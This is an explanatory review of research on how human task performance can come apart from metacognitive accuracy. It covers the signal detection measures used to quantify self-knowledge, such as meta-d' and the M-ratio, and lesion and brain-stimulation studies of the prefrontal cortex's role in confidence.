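# Dissociations between task competence and metacognitive accuracy in humans

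## Doing a task well and knowing how well you do it

People can do a task well while being wrong about how well they do it, how they do it, or whether they can do it at all. Psychologists treat such cases as dissociations between performance and metacognition, which means monitoring and judging one's own mental processes and using those judgements to decide what to do next. The most striking cases come from neurology. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond better than chance to things in a part of their visual field that they report as blind. In anosognosia, people deny or fail to notice their own deficit, such as a paralysed arm. Healthy people show milder dissociations in ordinary skills.

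Catching a ball is an example. When a ball comes straight at someone, they use the angle of their upward gaze to decide whether to run forwards or backwards. If the ball is on course for their eyes, that angle keeps rising throughout the flight, but more and more slowly, and catchers run at whatever speed keeps it rising that way. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked 24 students to imagine five throws and describe how their gaze would move. Accuracy ranged from 98% to 28% and was lowest for the ball caught at eye level, the throw that matters most for the skill. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does, and they were about as confident in this as in their correct descriptions. Nine other people then caught real balls while attending to their gaze, and picked one of seven descriptions straight afterwards. For the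 catch nearest eye level, one picked the right description, six chose the nearly correct "up, then constant", and two chose a sharp drop at the end, which fits a ball falling short.

### Monitoring and control

First-order performance is how well someone does the task itself, for instance how often they can tell a left tilt from a right tilt. A metacognitive judgement is a judgement about that performance. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) gives the example of an eye test, in which a patient who says the letters look blurred is judging their own eyesight, because the letters on the chart are sharp. Someone who is confident when right and doubtful when wrong has good metacognitive sensitivity, which psychologists measure with statistics such as meta-d'.

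The standard account of how such judgements connect to behaviour comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object-level, which does the remembering or perceiving, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Information flows between the two levels in both directions. Monitoring carries information about how the task is going up to the meta-level. Control runs from the meta-level down to the object-level, and starts, continues or stops an activity there. Control provides no information about the object-level, so it needs monitoring to be useful.

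A student learning vocabulary decides how well she needs to know each word, judges how well she knows it now, and keeps studying until her judgement reaches the target. Nothing in this process checks her judgement before the exam. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall all of them; on the test they recalled 49%. They controlled their study as intended, stopping when they thought they had finished, but their monitoring was wrong. The experiment allowed only one period of study per item, so it does not show that people who go back over the material misjudge it as badly.

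Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, describe two accounts of how people judge their own memory. On the direct-access account, people inspect the memory itself, so judgement and performance draw on the same information and should rise and fall together. On the inferential account, people rely on clues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and these can mislead them. The evidence favours the inferential account. For example, Fleming notes that larger type makes people more confident that they will recall a word but does not help them recall it. Still, the clues are usually good. In healthy people, confidence generally predicts performance, and people who are better at a task also tend to be better at judging their answers.

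Because monitoring is fallible, Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. An astronomer may trust what the telescope shows, but a specialist in optics studies how it distorts the image. Like the specialist, Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about themselves as data that need explaining.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" covers at least four different things.

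One kind of metacognitive judgement is confidence in a single answer, such as how sure someone is that Shakespeare was born in the 1560s or that the line they just saw tilted left. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows long alcohol abuse and poor nutrition, have trouble with such judgements. Fleming and Dolan describe a comparison in which these patients recognised as many correct answers as other amnesic patients but were worse at predicting which answers they would recognise.

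People may also lack access to how they reached an answer. In experiments that Fleming and Dolan recount, researchers asked people to choose between faces or supermarket goods, then secretly swapped the chosen item for the rejected one. People often failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing the item they had rejected. Those reasons cannot have been reports of how they chose, because they had not chosen that item.

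People also hold general beliefs about their abilities, such as being good at mathematics or hopeless at directions. Fleming suggests that these beliefs serve as a starting estimate for confidence in particular answers, which experience then adjusts, though he says psychologists know little about how this happens. Such beliefs can change without any change in ability. In one experiment he describes, researchers gave people false feedback about how their scores compared with other people's, which changed their confidence but not their accuracy or speed.

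The last kind is a picture of oneself as a thing in the world, with a body, a place and a past. The patient HM, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery, learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, but each day he had no memory of having done the task before and did not know that he had become practised at it. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that HM received and used spoken instructions every time, so he was drawing with some knowledge of facts, even though he lacked this fact about himself.

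Different kinds of self-knowledge can fail separately. The ball-catchers knew that they could catch, and knew who and where they were, but were wrong about how they did it. People's confidence before they answer and their confidence afterwards can also fail separately. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung report in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition* that patients with damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobe, were poor at predicting which words they would recognise but as good as healthy people at judging their answers afterwards. Patients with damage further out to the side, tested on faces, showed the reverse.

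### What a dissociation shows

Two abilities dissociate when brain damage impairs one and spares the other. The dissociation is single if one patient can do task I but not task II, and double if a second patient shows the reverse.

The difference matters because damage can disrupt some tasks more easily than others. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the idea to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed temporal lobe damage that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This might mean only that the visual ability is more easily damaged. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch would be evidence against this interpretation.

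Memory research shows what the second patient can add. The leading theory of the 1960s held that new memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory. HM's case fit this theory. He could repeat six digits in order but could not store new events, as if his surgery had removed only the later stage. KF, after a head injury, could repeat only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of KF, he called the case theoretically impossible, but the theory turned out to be wrong.

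Nelson and Narens's scheme is also a hierarchy, since the meta-level needs something to monitor. It allows monitoring to fail while performance stays intact. Some amnesic patients show the opposite pattern, remembering little but judging fairly well what they will recognise. This pattern has a limit, because someone who guesses at random on every question has no knowledge for their confidence to reflect.

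One sound case is enough to show that good performance can occur without accurate self-judgement. Showing that the brain has separate machinery for performing and for judging takes much more evidence, and even a double dissociation does not prove it. Davies calls the reasoning an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can always overturn. Chater (2003) illustrates the problem with food allergies in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet nobody concludes that people have a separate digestive system for each food. Two tasks may share nearly all their components and differ in one small component each, and damage to those components will produce a clean double dissociation. Chater does not dismiss the evidence from patients, and even a single dissociation can rule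 out a class of theories if no theory in that class can reproduce it.

The oldest of several problems in finding a sound dissociation is that one task may be harder than the other. A patient who reads common words but fails on rare ones probably has a single damaged reading system, and rare words are harder to read. Rating one's confidence on a fine scale may likewise be harder than pressing a left or right button, so a mild general impairment could show up in the ratings alone. A double dissociation does not always rule this out. Suppose that patient A, with mild damage, scores 95 out of 100 on task I and 70 on task II, while patient B, with severe damage, scores 10 and 30. Each does better on a different task, but a single damaged system would give the same scores if performance on task I held up until the damage was heavy and then collapsed, while performance on task II declined steadily.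 Davies, following Shallice, explains that a crossover between patients rules this out. A would have to score higher than B on task I, and B higher than A on task II, but here A scores higher on both.

Noisy measures can also mislead, mostly in research on healthy people. Experimenters often give one test of performance and another of awareness, then look only at the people whose awareness score is no better than chance. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, shows that if the awareness test is short or unreliable, some people who saw the stimulus will score at chance through bad luck, and their good performance will then look unconscious. They would tend to score higher if tested again, which is regression to the mean. Unreliable awareness tests are common. *Progressing, not regressing* examined the awareness measures in 18 experiments, and only four reached a conventional standard of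 reliability. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, warn against concluding that two abilities are unrelated because measures of them do not correlate, since noise alone can hide a correlation.

Much of the evidence about brain damage comes from single patients. Researchers usually define a dissociation in such a patient as one score below the normal range and one within it, so a patient who falls just below the cutoff on one task and just above it on the other qualifies, though the two scores hardly differ. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) tested the conventional criteria and found that they very often indicate a dissociation in patients who are equally impaired on both tasks. Requiring a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores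 helps, but McIntosh (2017) pointed out in a talk on these methods that comparisons of one patient with a control group have inherently low statistical power, so they will miss real dissociations. To learn anything about people in general from one patient, a researcher also has to assume that the patient's mind was organized like everyone else's before the injury.

### Missing and false self-models

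A self-model is a system's representation of its own states, abilities or existence, and it can be missing or false. Reed and colleagues found both when they asked 18 people, all good at ball games by their own account, how they knew which way to run for a catch. Some answered "experience" but could not say what experience had taught them. Others had the theory that a catcher should stay put if the ball peaks halfway between thrower and catcher, and run forwards if it peaks nearer the thrower. This theory is false, because a person facing the ball cannot see when it peaks, and fielders start running the right way before it does. Only one of the 18, a physics student working out an answer on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and got its use wrong.

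A system can do a good deal without a self-model. Fleming distinguishes uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own decisions. When people judge something by sight and touch together, they give more weight to whichever sense is more precise at the time. This requires some record of uncertainty but no belief about oneself. The two can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A monkey that declines a difficult choice may be responding to an ambiguous picture, or it may be judging that it would probably get the answer wrong.

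A false self-model does harm only when it guides behaviour. People with the mistaken theory about the ball's highest point still catch balls because they don't use the theory when they run. Nelson and Leonesio's learners got half the test wrong because they acted on their belief that they knew the material.

The same question arises for artificial reasoners, such as programs that prove theorems, write software or answer questions in ordinary language: whether a capable one needs an accurate model of itself. Nelson and Narens cite a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby for the view that a system must contain a model of any process it steers towards a goal. This suggests that a program able to correct its own reasoning needs a model of that reasoning, but leaves open how much the model must cover and how accurate it must be. A program might need good estimates of which of its answers are right,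 but no account of how it reached them. It might need an accurate model of the limits of its abilities, but no representation of itself as a program running on particular machines that people can alter or switch off. Or it might reason well with a largely false self-model, as the ball-catchers catch well with theirs.

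## Measuring self-knowledge apart from performance

To show that someone performs well but judges their own answers badly, a researcher has to measure performance and self-judgement separately. The obvious measure of self-judgement, the correlation between being sure and being right, depends on both. In an experiment, people might look at 1,000 faint patches of stripes, decide whether each tilts left or right, and say after every answer whether they are sure of it. The researcher would code "sure" and "right" as 1 and "unsure" and "wrong" as 0, then calculate an ordinary correlation coefficient, called phi when both variables have only two values.

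| Person and task | Right answers | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 800 | 634 | 90 | 0.31 |
| Ben | 800 | 123 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Ana, fainter stripes | 599 | 401 | 227 | 0.10 |

Ben and Ana get equally many answers right, but Ben's correlation is about half of Ana's, so by this measure he knows himself less well. However, he seldom says he is sure, and he was right on 123 of the 125 occasions when he did. Ana's correlation drops to a third when the stripes get fainter, although she decides when to say "sure" in the same way as before.

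Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of someone so shy that they rate every answer as a guess. Because the ratings never vary, they cannot correlate with accuracy, even if the person privately knows which answers are right. Gamma, a rank correlation popular in memory research, is also affected by people's willingness to report confidence, so a researcher who uses it to compare two groups may mistake a difference in that willingness for a difference in insight.

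### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. When a person judges whether a patch of stripes tilts left or right, the theory assumes that the patch produces some amount of evidence in their brain, on a scale from "clearly left" to "clearly right". Noise makes this amount vary, so right-tilted patches produce a bell curve of values, and left-tilted patches produce another of the same width, lower on the scale. Where the curves overlap, the person cannot be certain which kind of patch they saw. They have to choose a cut-off, called the criterion, and answer "right" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

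Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two proportions are enough to work out the distance. The hit rate is the proportion of right-tilted patches to which the person answers "right", and the false alarm rate is the proportion of left-tilted patches to which they give the same answer. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.80) = 0.84. Then

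d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

and the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

Ana has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, so her d' is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and her criterion is 0. Suppose the researcher fines her each time she wrongly answers "right", and she responds by raising her criterion half a standard deviation. Her hit rate falls to 0.63 and her false alarm rate to 0.09. Her accuracy drops from 80% to 77%, which looks like a slight decline in eyesight, but her d' is 1.67, unchanged apart from rounding. A strict criterion can also lead people to deny seeing something when some evidence of it has reached them, which matters for interpreting blindsight.

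### Does confidence separate right from wrong?

Confidence adds two more cut-offs, one on each side of the criterion. Evidence near the criterion could easily have come from either kind of patch, but evidence far from it probably came from one kind. Ana says "sure" when the evidence is more than half a standard deviation from her criterion, and Ben when it is more than two from his. Both use all the evidence they have. These cut-offs, with a d' of 1.68 for the clearer stripes and 0.5 for the fainter ones, produce every number in the table above.

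Psychologists call the judgement about the stimulus type 1 and the judgement about one's own answer type 2. A type 2 hit is saying "sure" after a right answer, and a type 2 false alarm is saying it after a wrong one. Some researchers put these rates straight into the formula for d'. This gives about 0.9 for Ana and about 1.3 for Ben, so the result still depends on how readily they say "sure". Fleming and Lau explain that the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, but the evidence behind right and wrong answers does not form such curves because the type 1 criterion splits the original ones.

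A method that avoids this assumption uses a confidence scale with several steps. The researcher treats each step in turn as the dividing line between "sure" and "unsure", plots the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false alarm rate, and measures the area under the resulting curve (AUC2). AUC2 is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. In theory it does not depend on a person's willingness to say "sure", but it does depend on the difficulty of the task, since someone who is guessing cannot know which guesses were lucky.

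The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised meta-d' to deal with difficulty. Given a person's d' and criterion, signal detection theory fixes how well an ideal observer, who rates confidence using all the evidence behind the answer, could separate right answers from wrong ones. Maniscalco and Lau run this calculation backwards. They take a person's actual confidence ratings and work out what d' an ideal observer would need in order to produce them. This value is meta-d'. It is on the same scale as d', so dividing one by the other gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency, the M-ratio:

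M-ratio = meta-d' / d'.

Cara has the same hits and false alarms as Ana, so her d' is also 1.68. She says "sure" after 72% of her right answers and 51% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d' who said "sure" after 72% of right answers would say it after only 35% of wrong ones. Cara's ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.01, who would get 69% of the answers right, compared with Cara's 80%. Her M-ratio is 1.01 / 1.68 = 0.60. Ana and Ben both have an M-ratio of 1.

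Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between making the decision and judging it, so Cara's ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss of 40%. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against assuming this. Cara's ratio would also fall below 1 if she lost no evidence but her cut-offs for "sure" drifted from one trial to the next. Mixing easy and hard patches raises the ratio, because people can tell which patches were easy. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when people notice a mistake just after answering.

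Chance affects the ratio as well. *metasignal* (2026), a software package for computing these measures, includes a simulated observer whose confidence follows the evidence exactly, so its true ratio is 1. Over 800 trials, its measured d' was 1.93 and its meta-d' was 1.84, a ratio of 0.955.

### Calibration

The M-ratio does not measure whether confidence is too high or too low overall. A stated probability of being right is easy to check, unlike a rating of 4 on a four-point scale. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A calibration curve plots the proportion of right answers against stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence, which Fleming and Lau describe as the typical finding.

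The Brier score combines calibration with sensitivity. For each answer, the researcher takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The average of these squares is the Brier score, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R.

O is the proportion of right answers multiplied by the proportion of wrong ones, so it depends only on performance. C, for calibration, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are right at that level. R, for resolution, is how widely the proportion right varies between levels of confidence, and it is larger for people whose confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose three people each answer 100 questions and get 60 right, so O is 0.24 for all of them.

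| Person | Stated confidence | Right answers | C | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Emil | 90% on 60, 80% on 40 | 60 of 60, 0 of 40 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| Finn | 60% on 40, 80% on 40, 100% on 20 | 18 of 40, 26 of 40, 16 of 20 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.248 |

Dora is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity, because her ratings don't distinguish her 40 wrong answers from the right ones. Emil, whose numbers come from an example of Fleming and Lau's, is very overconfident, but his ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Someone who knew how he uses the scale could keep the answers he rated 90% and discard the rest. Dora still has a better Brier score than Emil. Finn has both faults to a lesser degree. His calibration curve rises, but it lies entirely below the diagonal.

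Many studies ask people to rate their ability only once and compare the rating with a test score. Fleming and Lau point out that a gap between the two could come from bias or from poor sensitivity, and that a single rating is not enough to tell which. This matters for the claim that poor performers fail to see their own errors.

### Testing the measures

Rahnev tested 17 measures of metacognitive ability on data from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people rated their confidence. He used six experiments in which 1,091 people made two-choice judgements about what they saw, and left out 58 people whose answers were too close to chance, too close to perfect or too uniform. Nine of the measures already existed. He made the other eight by comparing each of four simple measures, such as phi and AUC2, with the value that signal detection theory predicts, once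 as a ratio and once as a difference.

To check validity, he lowered confidence by a point on some right answers and raised it by a point on some wrong ones, altering 2%, 4% or 6% of trials. Every measure fell, as a valid measure should. In one experiment, average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72. To check precision, he compared the size of the fall with the measure's usual variation between batches of trials. Altering 2% of the ratings lowered scores by about one standard deviation in batches of 400 trials, but by only a third of one in batches of 50. Sixteen measures were about equally precise.

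He then compared easier with harder stimuli, and ratings that he had recoded to be higher or lower overall. The table gives the effects on seven of the measures as Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Same-day consistency is the correlation between scores from odd and even trials, using 100 trials. Agreement between days is the test-retest reliability, using 400 trials.

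| Measure | Easier stimuli | Higher confidence | Same-day consistency | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| AUC2 | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

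Meta-noise is the amount of random variation a model must add to a person's confidence cut-offs to reproduce their ratings. AUC2 and meta-d' both went up with a general rise in confidence, though in theory they should be unaffected. The M-ratio removed most of the effect of performance but overcorrected slightly. A person's tendency to favour one answer over the other hardly affected any measure, though only ten people took part in that experiment. No measure did best on every test. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, with meta-noise as a check when differences in overall confidence are a concern, because they move the two measures in opposite directions.

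In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) tested whether task performance influences measures of metacognition. From the 6,912 people in the Confidence Database, he kept the 1,757 who had completed at least 400 trials and had a d' above 0.5. He computed d' from one half of each person's trials and metacognitive efficiency from the other half, so that chance errors in d' could not create a false relationship between the two. With each extra unit of d', the M-ratio fell by 0.08 and the difference between meta-d' and d' fell by 0.17. The M-ratio's slope is fairly small, since a typical M-ratio is about 0.8. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the slope in his main analysis, but a weak negative correlation remained when he pooled everyone. He concluded that no current measure is independent of performance.

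Simulated observers that added a fixed amount of noise when reporting their confidence showed much the same pattern, so the pattern need not reflect any real difference in self-knowledge. Guggenmos allows that a real relationship may exist as well, perhaps because people who are bad at a task are also worse at monitoring it, or because people have to divide limited mental resources between the task and the monitoring.

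Maniscalco and Lau's method was attractive partly because it seemed to need no particular theory of how people form their confidence. In *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023) simulated people according to six such theories. The M-ratio was unaffected by performance and the placement of cut-offs under only one theory, in which people draw on a separate sample of evidence when they rate their confidence. Under the other five, it varied with them for at least some settings, with correlations from negligible to very large. Two groups with different M-ratios may therefore differ only in how well they do the task.

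### Newer measures

Metacognition can also be measured without assuming that a person's evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, measure how much information a person's answers and confidence together give about the truth, in bits, where one bit settles a left-or-right question. Among people who get 70% right, someone with the same chance of being right on every answer conveys 0.12 bits per answer, someone whose evidence follows the bell curves conveys 0.18, and someone who knows the answer for certain 40% of the time and otherwise guesses conveys 0.40. The last two people convey different amounts although both make the best possible use of their evidence. A measure that assumes bell curves can therefore misjudge people on general knowledge quizzes, where they often either know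 the answer or don't.

Relative metainformation, a measure from Meyen and colleagues, ranges from 0, the least information possible for a given accuracy, to 1, the most possible. It does not measure calibration, because it replaces each stated confidence level with the proportion of answers at that level that were correct. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen plan to apply Rahnev's tests to measures of this kind.

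In learning tasks the difficulty changes as people learn, and this distorts the M-ratio. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, studied 54 people who chose between two slot machines and rated their confidence in each choice. The better machine became the worse one every 18 to 22 rounds. The researchers fitted a simple learning model separately to each person's choices and confidence ratings, then had both versions play the game. The version fitted to choices picked the better machine 76% of the time, and the version fitted to confidence did so 71% of the time. Each person's metacognitive efficiency is the second score divided by the first. It showed no significant correlation with how well people played (r = −0.07), but 54 people are too few to rule out a modest one. The model was also only a rough description of the players,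 who picked the better machine 86% of the time.

### Scores for individuals

Averaging over a group partly cancels measurement errors, but this doesn't help with claims about one person. In the only data set Rahnev found with enough repeated testing, 70 people did the same task on six days. The M-ratio's test-retest reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and 0.42 with 400. Even with 400 trials, lasting differences between people account for less than half of the variation in their scores. If some feature of the brain truly correlated at 0.5 with people's lasting metacognitive efficiency, the expected correlation in a single session would be about 0.32 with 400 trials and 0.20 with 50, even if the brain feature were measured perfectly.

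Meta-d' is more reliable than the M-ratio, at 0.71, but it depends heavily on d', which has a reliability of 0.84. Some of the apparent stability of people's insight may therefore come from stable task performance. Part of the M-ratio's unreliability could be real change from day to day, since Rahnev found that the M-ratio was consistent within a day. Guggenmos, who also compared trials from the same sitting, found a consistency of 0.6 or less in studies with fewer than 400 trials. Rahnev thinks this is because many of those studies mixed different conditions. Both recommend at least 400 trials per person for research on individual differences, and Guggenmos advises setting the difficulty so that people get about 80% right.

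Metacognitive bias is much easier to measure. In *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025) found from 103 studies that estimates of a person's average confidence settle after about 50 trials. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a 40-trial game 15 times over eight weeks, and their average confidence had a test-retest reliability of 0.86. A short test can show that someone tends to be more confident than other people, but showing that their confidence is unusually poor at separating right answers from wrong ones takes hundreds of trials, preferably over several days and at a difficulty that gives them the same d' as the comparison group.

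## Whether monitoring is a separate faculty of the brain

One part of the brain might do a task while another judges how well it went. Damage to the judging part would then make a person's confidence ratings less accurate without making their answers worse. Researchers have looked for this pattern in healthy people, in patients after brain surgery, and in volunteers whose brain activity they disrupted with magnetic pulses. The meaning of such a pattern would depend on how confidence arises.

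### How confidence might arise

In the simplest model, confidence comes directly from the evidence behind the choice, as it does for the ideal observer in signal detection theory. Fleming and Dolan call this direct translation. It implies that two people who do a task equally well, and lean equally towards each answer, must judge their own answers equally accurately. People could not lose insight without also performing worse. They also could not notice a slip just after answering, because the evidence would always favour the answer they gave. Fleming and Dolan consider the model refuted because people still differ in metacognitive accuracy when experimenters equalise their performance.

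A noisy-readout model still uses a single source of evidence for both the choice and the confidence rating, but adds random error between the two. Damage to the readout can therefore impair confidence ratings without affecting the choice, whereas damage to the evidence impairs both. Someone with no evidence for the choice also has none for the rating.

In a second-order model, the brain estimates the chance of being right partly from evidence that the choice did not use. Del Cul and colleagues, as described by Fleming and Dolan, proposed that evidence builds up along two routes, one leading to the forced choice and the other to the report of having seen something. They wanted to explain why patients with prefrontal damage needed a stronger stimulus than healthy people before they would say they saw it, although they identified it just as well. Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed a model with a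 single store of evidence that keeps filling after the choice, so confidence can draw on information that came too late for the answer.

| Model | M-ratio | Can damage harm confidence alone? | Can confidence be informative when accuracy is at chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 1 | No | No |
| Noisy readout | 1 or lower | Yes | No |
| Second-order | Above or below 1 | Yes | Yes |

The case of a patient who performs normally but has poor insight rules out only the view that confidence is a direct translation of the evidence behind the answer. The patient could have damage to a separate monitoring faculty, or to an easily disrupted last step in a single process that produces both answers and confidence. Evidence for a second source of confidence would be much stronger if people who answer at chance were still more confident when they were correct.

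### Insight and brain structure in healthy people

In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010), Fleming, Weil and colleagues looked for differences in insight among people who performed equally well. Their 32 volunteers saw two displays of six striped patches, one after the other, and said which display contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer made the patch fainter after right answers and clearer after wrong ones, so everyone got between 70% and 74% right. AUC2, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, still ranged from 0.55, close to chance, to 0.75. AUC2 did not correlate significantly with accuracy, and AUC2 scores from the two halves of each person's trials correlated at 0.69.

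People with higher AUC2 had more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, directly behind the forehead. The volume of this region was not significantly related to d' or average confidence. People with higher AUC2 also had more orderly nerve fibres in the part of the corpus callosum that links the left and right prefrontal areas.

The comparison with d' is weaker than it looks because the experiment deliberately removed most of the variation in d', leaving little for brain structure to correlate with. The scans also cannot show whether a larger region improves insight, practice at judging oneself enlarges the region, or something else affects both.

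### Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

A lesion study can test whether insight depends on the anterior prefrontal cortex. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven patients who had lost tissue there in surgery for tumours or epilepsy. The comparison groups were 11 patients who had had surgery on the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, and 19 healthy people. All the patients were at least six months past surgery.

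In the perceptual task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds and people chose the one with more dots. The computer adjusted the difference between the circles to keep accuracy steady. In the memory task, people studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then picked the studied word from each of a series of pairs. They did 200 trials of each task and rated their confidence after every answer.

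| | Anterior prefrontal patients | Temporal lobe patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence, dots (1 to 6) | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| M-ratio, dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| M-ratio, words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The anterior prefrontal patients judged the dots as accurately as everyone else, without needing a larger difference between the circles, and were about as confident overall. But their confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right, with an M-ratio about half that of the healthy group. Their confidence about the words was as informative as anyone's. This loss of insight for dots but not words, compared with healthy people, was statistically significant (P = 0.010) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for IQ, sex and lesion size.

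Seven patients is a small sample, and each M-ratio came from 200 trials, half the number that later work recommends for measuring individuals. The comparison with the temporal lobe patients, which tests whether any brain surgery would have the same effect, was borderline, with P = 0.059 on one test and P = 0.044 on another. The researchers also left out a healthy volunteer whose meta-d' for the dots was negative, because they could not take its logarithm. Counting that person's ratio as zero would lower the healthy average only to about 0.84.

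The spared memory judgements are harder to interpret. Fleming and colleagues point out that they found only a single dissociation, so judging one's perception may just be more demanding than judging one's memory. The computer also kept the dots at a nearly constant difficulty, while the words varied in how memorable they were and how long people had studied them. Mixed difficulty raises the M-ratio, so it may have inflated the patients' M-ratios for memory.

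Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018), in *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection*, tested ten other surgical patients. Nine had lost the whole right anterior prefrontal cortex. The tenth, known as PR, had lost the region on both sides, in an operation that removed about 200 cubic centimetres of tissue. All ten had metacognitive scores in the normal range on a perceptual task and had gone back to their usual work and social lives.

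Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal Resection*, an account of this study, attributes the result to the patients' tumours. These were low-grade gliomas, which grow so slowly that other parts of the brain can take over functions before surgery. This may be right, though some of the patients with poor insight had also had tumours, and a score in the normal range does not rule out a decline from a high starting point. Even so, PR's case is hard to reconcile with the idea that insight is fixed in one region behind the forehead. An adult can apparently judge their own perception normally without that region, at least if the brain has had years to adapt.

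### Disturbing the prefrontal cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the scalp, avoids the problem of slow adaptation because it disturbs a patch of cortex in a healthy brain for only minutes. Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues (2010) applied it to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, above and behind the anterior region, on both sides of the head. Twenty people saw a square and a diamond for 33 milliseconds, said which was on the left, and rated their view as clear or unclear. After the pulses, their meta-d' fell while their accuracy stayed near 75%, where the computer held it. Sham stimulation did not lower meta-d'.

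In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce the result. They used the original software and tested 90 people in five groups, with real pulses to the top of the head as the control. They found no loss of insight in this experiment or in a second one, which compared each of 27 people with themselves.

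The two teams disagreed about which participants to include. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a hit rate or false alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, whether in the answers or in the confidence ratings. The z function, which is used to calculate d' and meta-d' from these rates, is very steep near 0% and 100%. Raising a hit rate from 50% to 54% increases z by 0.10, but raising it from 95% to 99% increases z by 0.68, so a few lucky trials can change meta-d' a lot. This rule and some smaller problems left 53 of the 90 participants. The rule would have left only seven of the original 20.

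Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation to prefrontal cortex*, objected that the exclusions removed a real effect. In their computer simulations, excluding such people did not reduce false positives. They added that the new data did show an effect when everyone was included. Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Ruby et al*, replied that this effect appeared in only one of two experiments, using one of several methods of estimating meta-d' and a one-tailed test (P = 0.03). Two other methods gave P values of about 0.65. The effect also seemed to come from an unexplained improvement in the control group, not from a loss after prefrontal stimulation.

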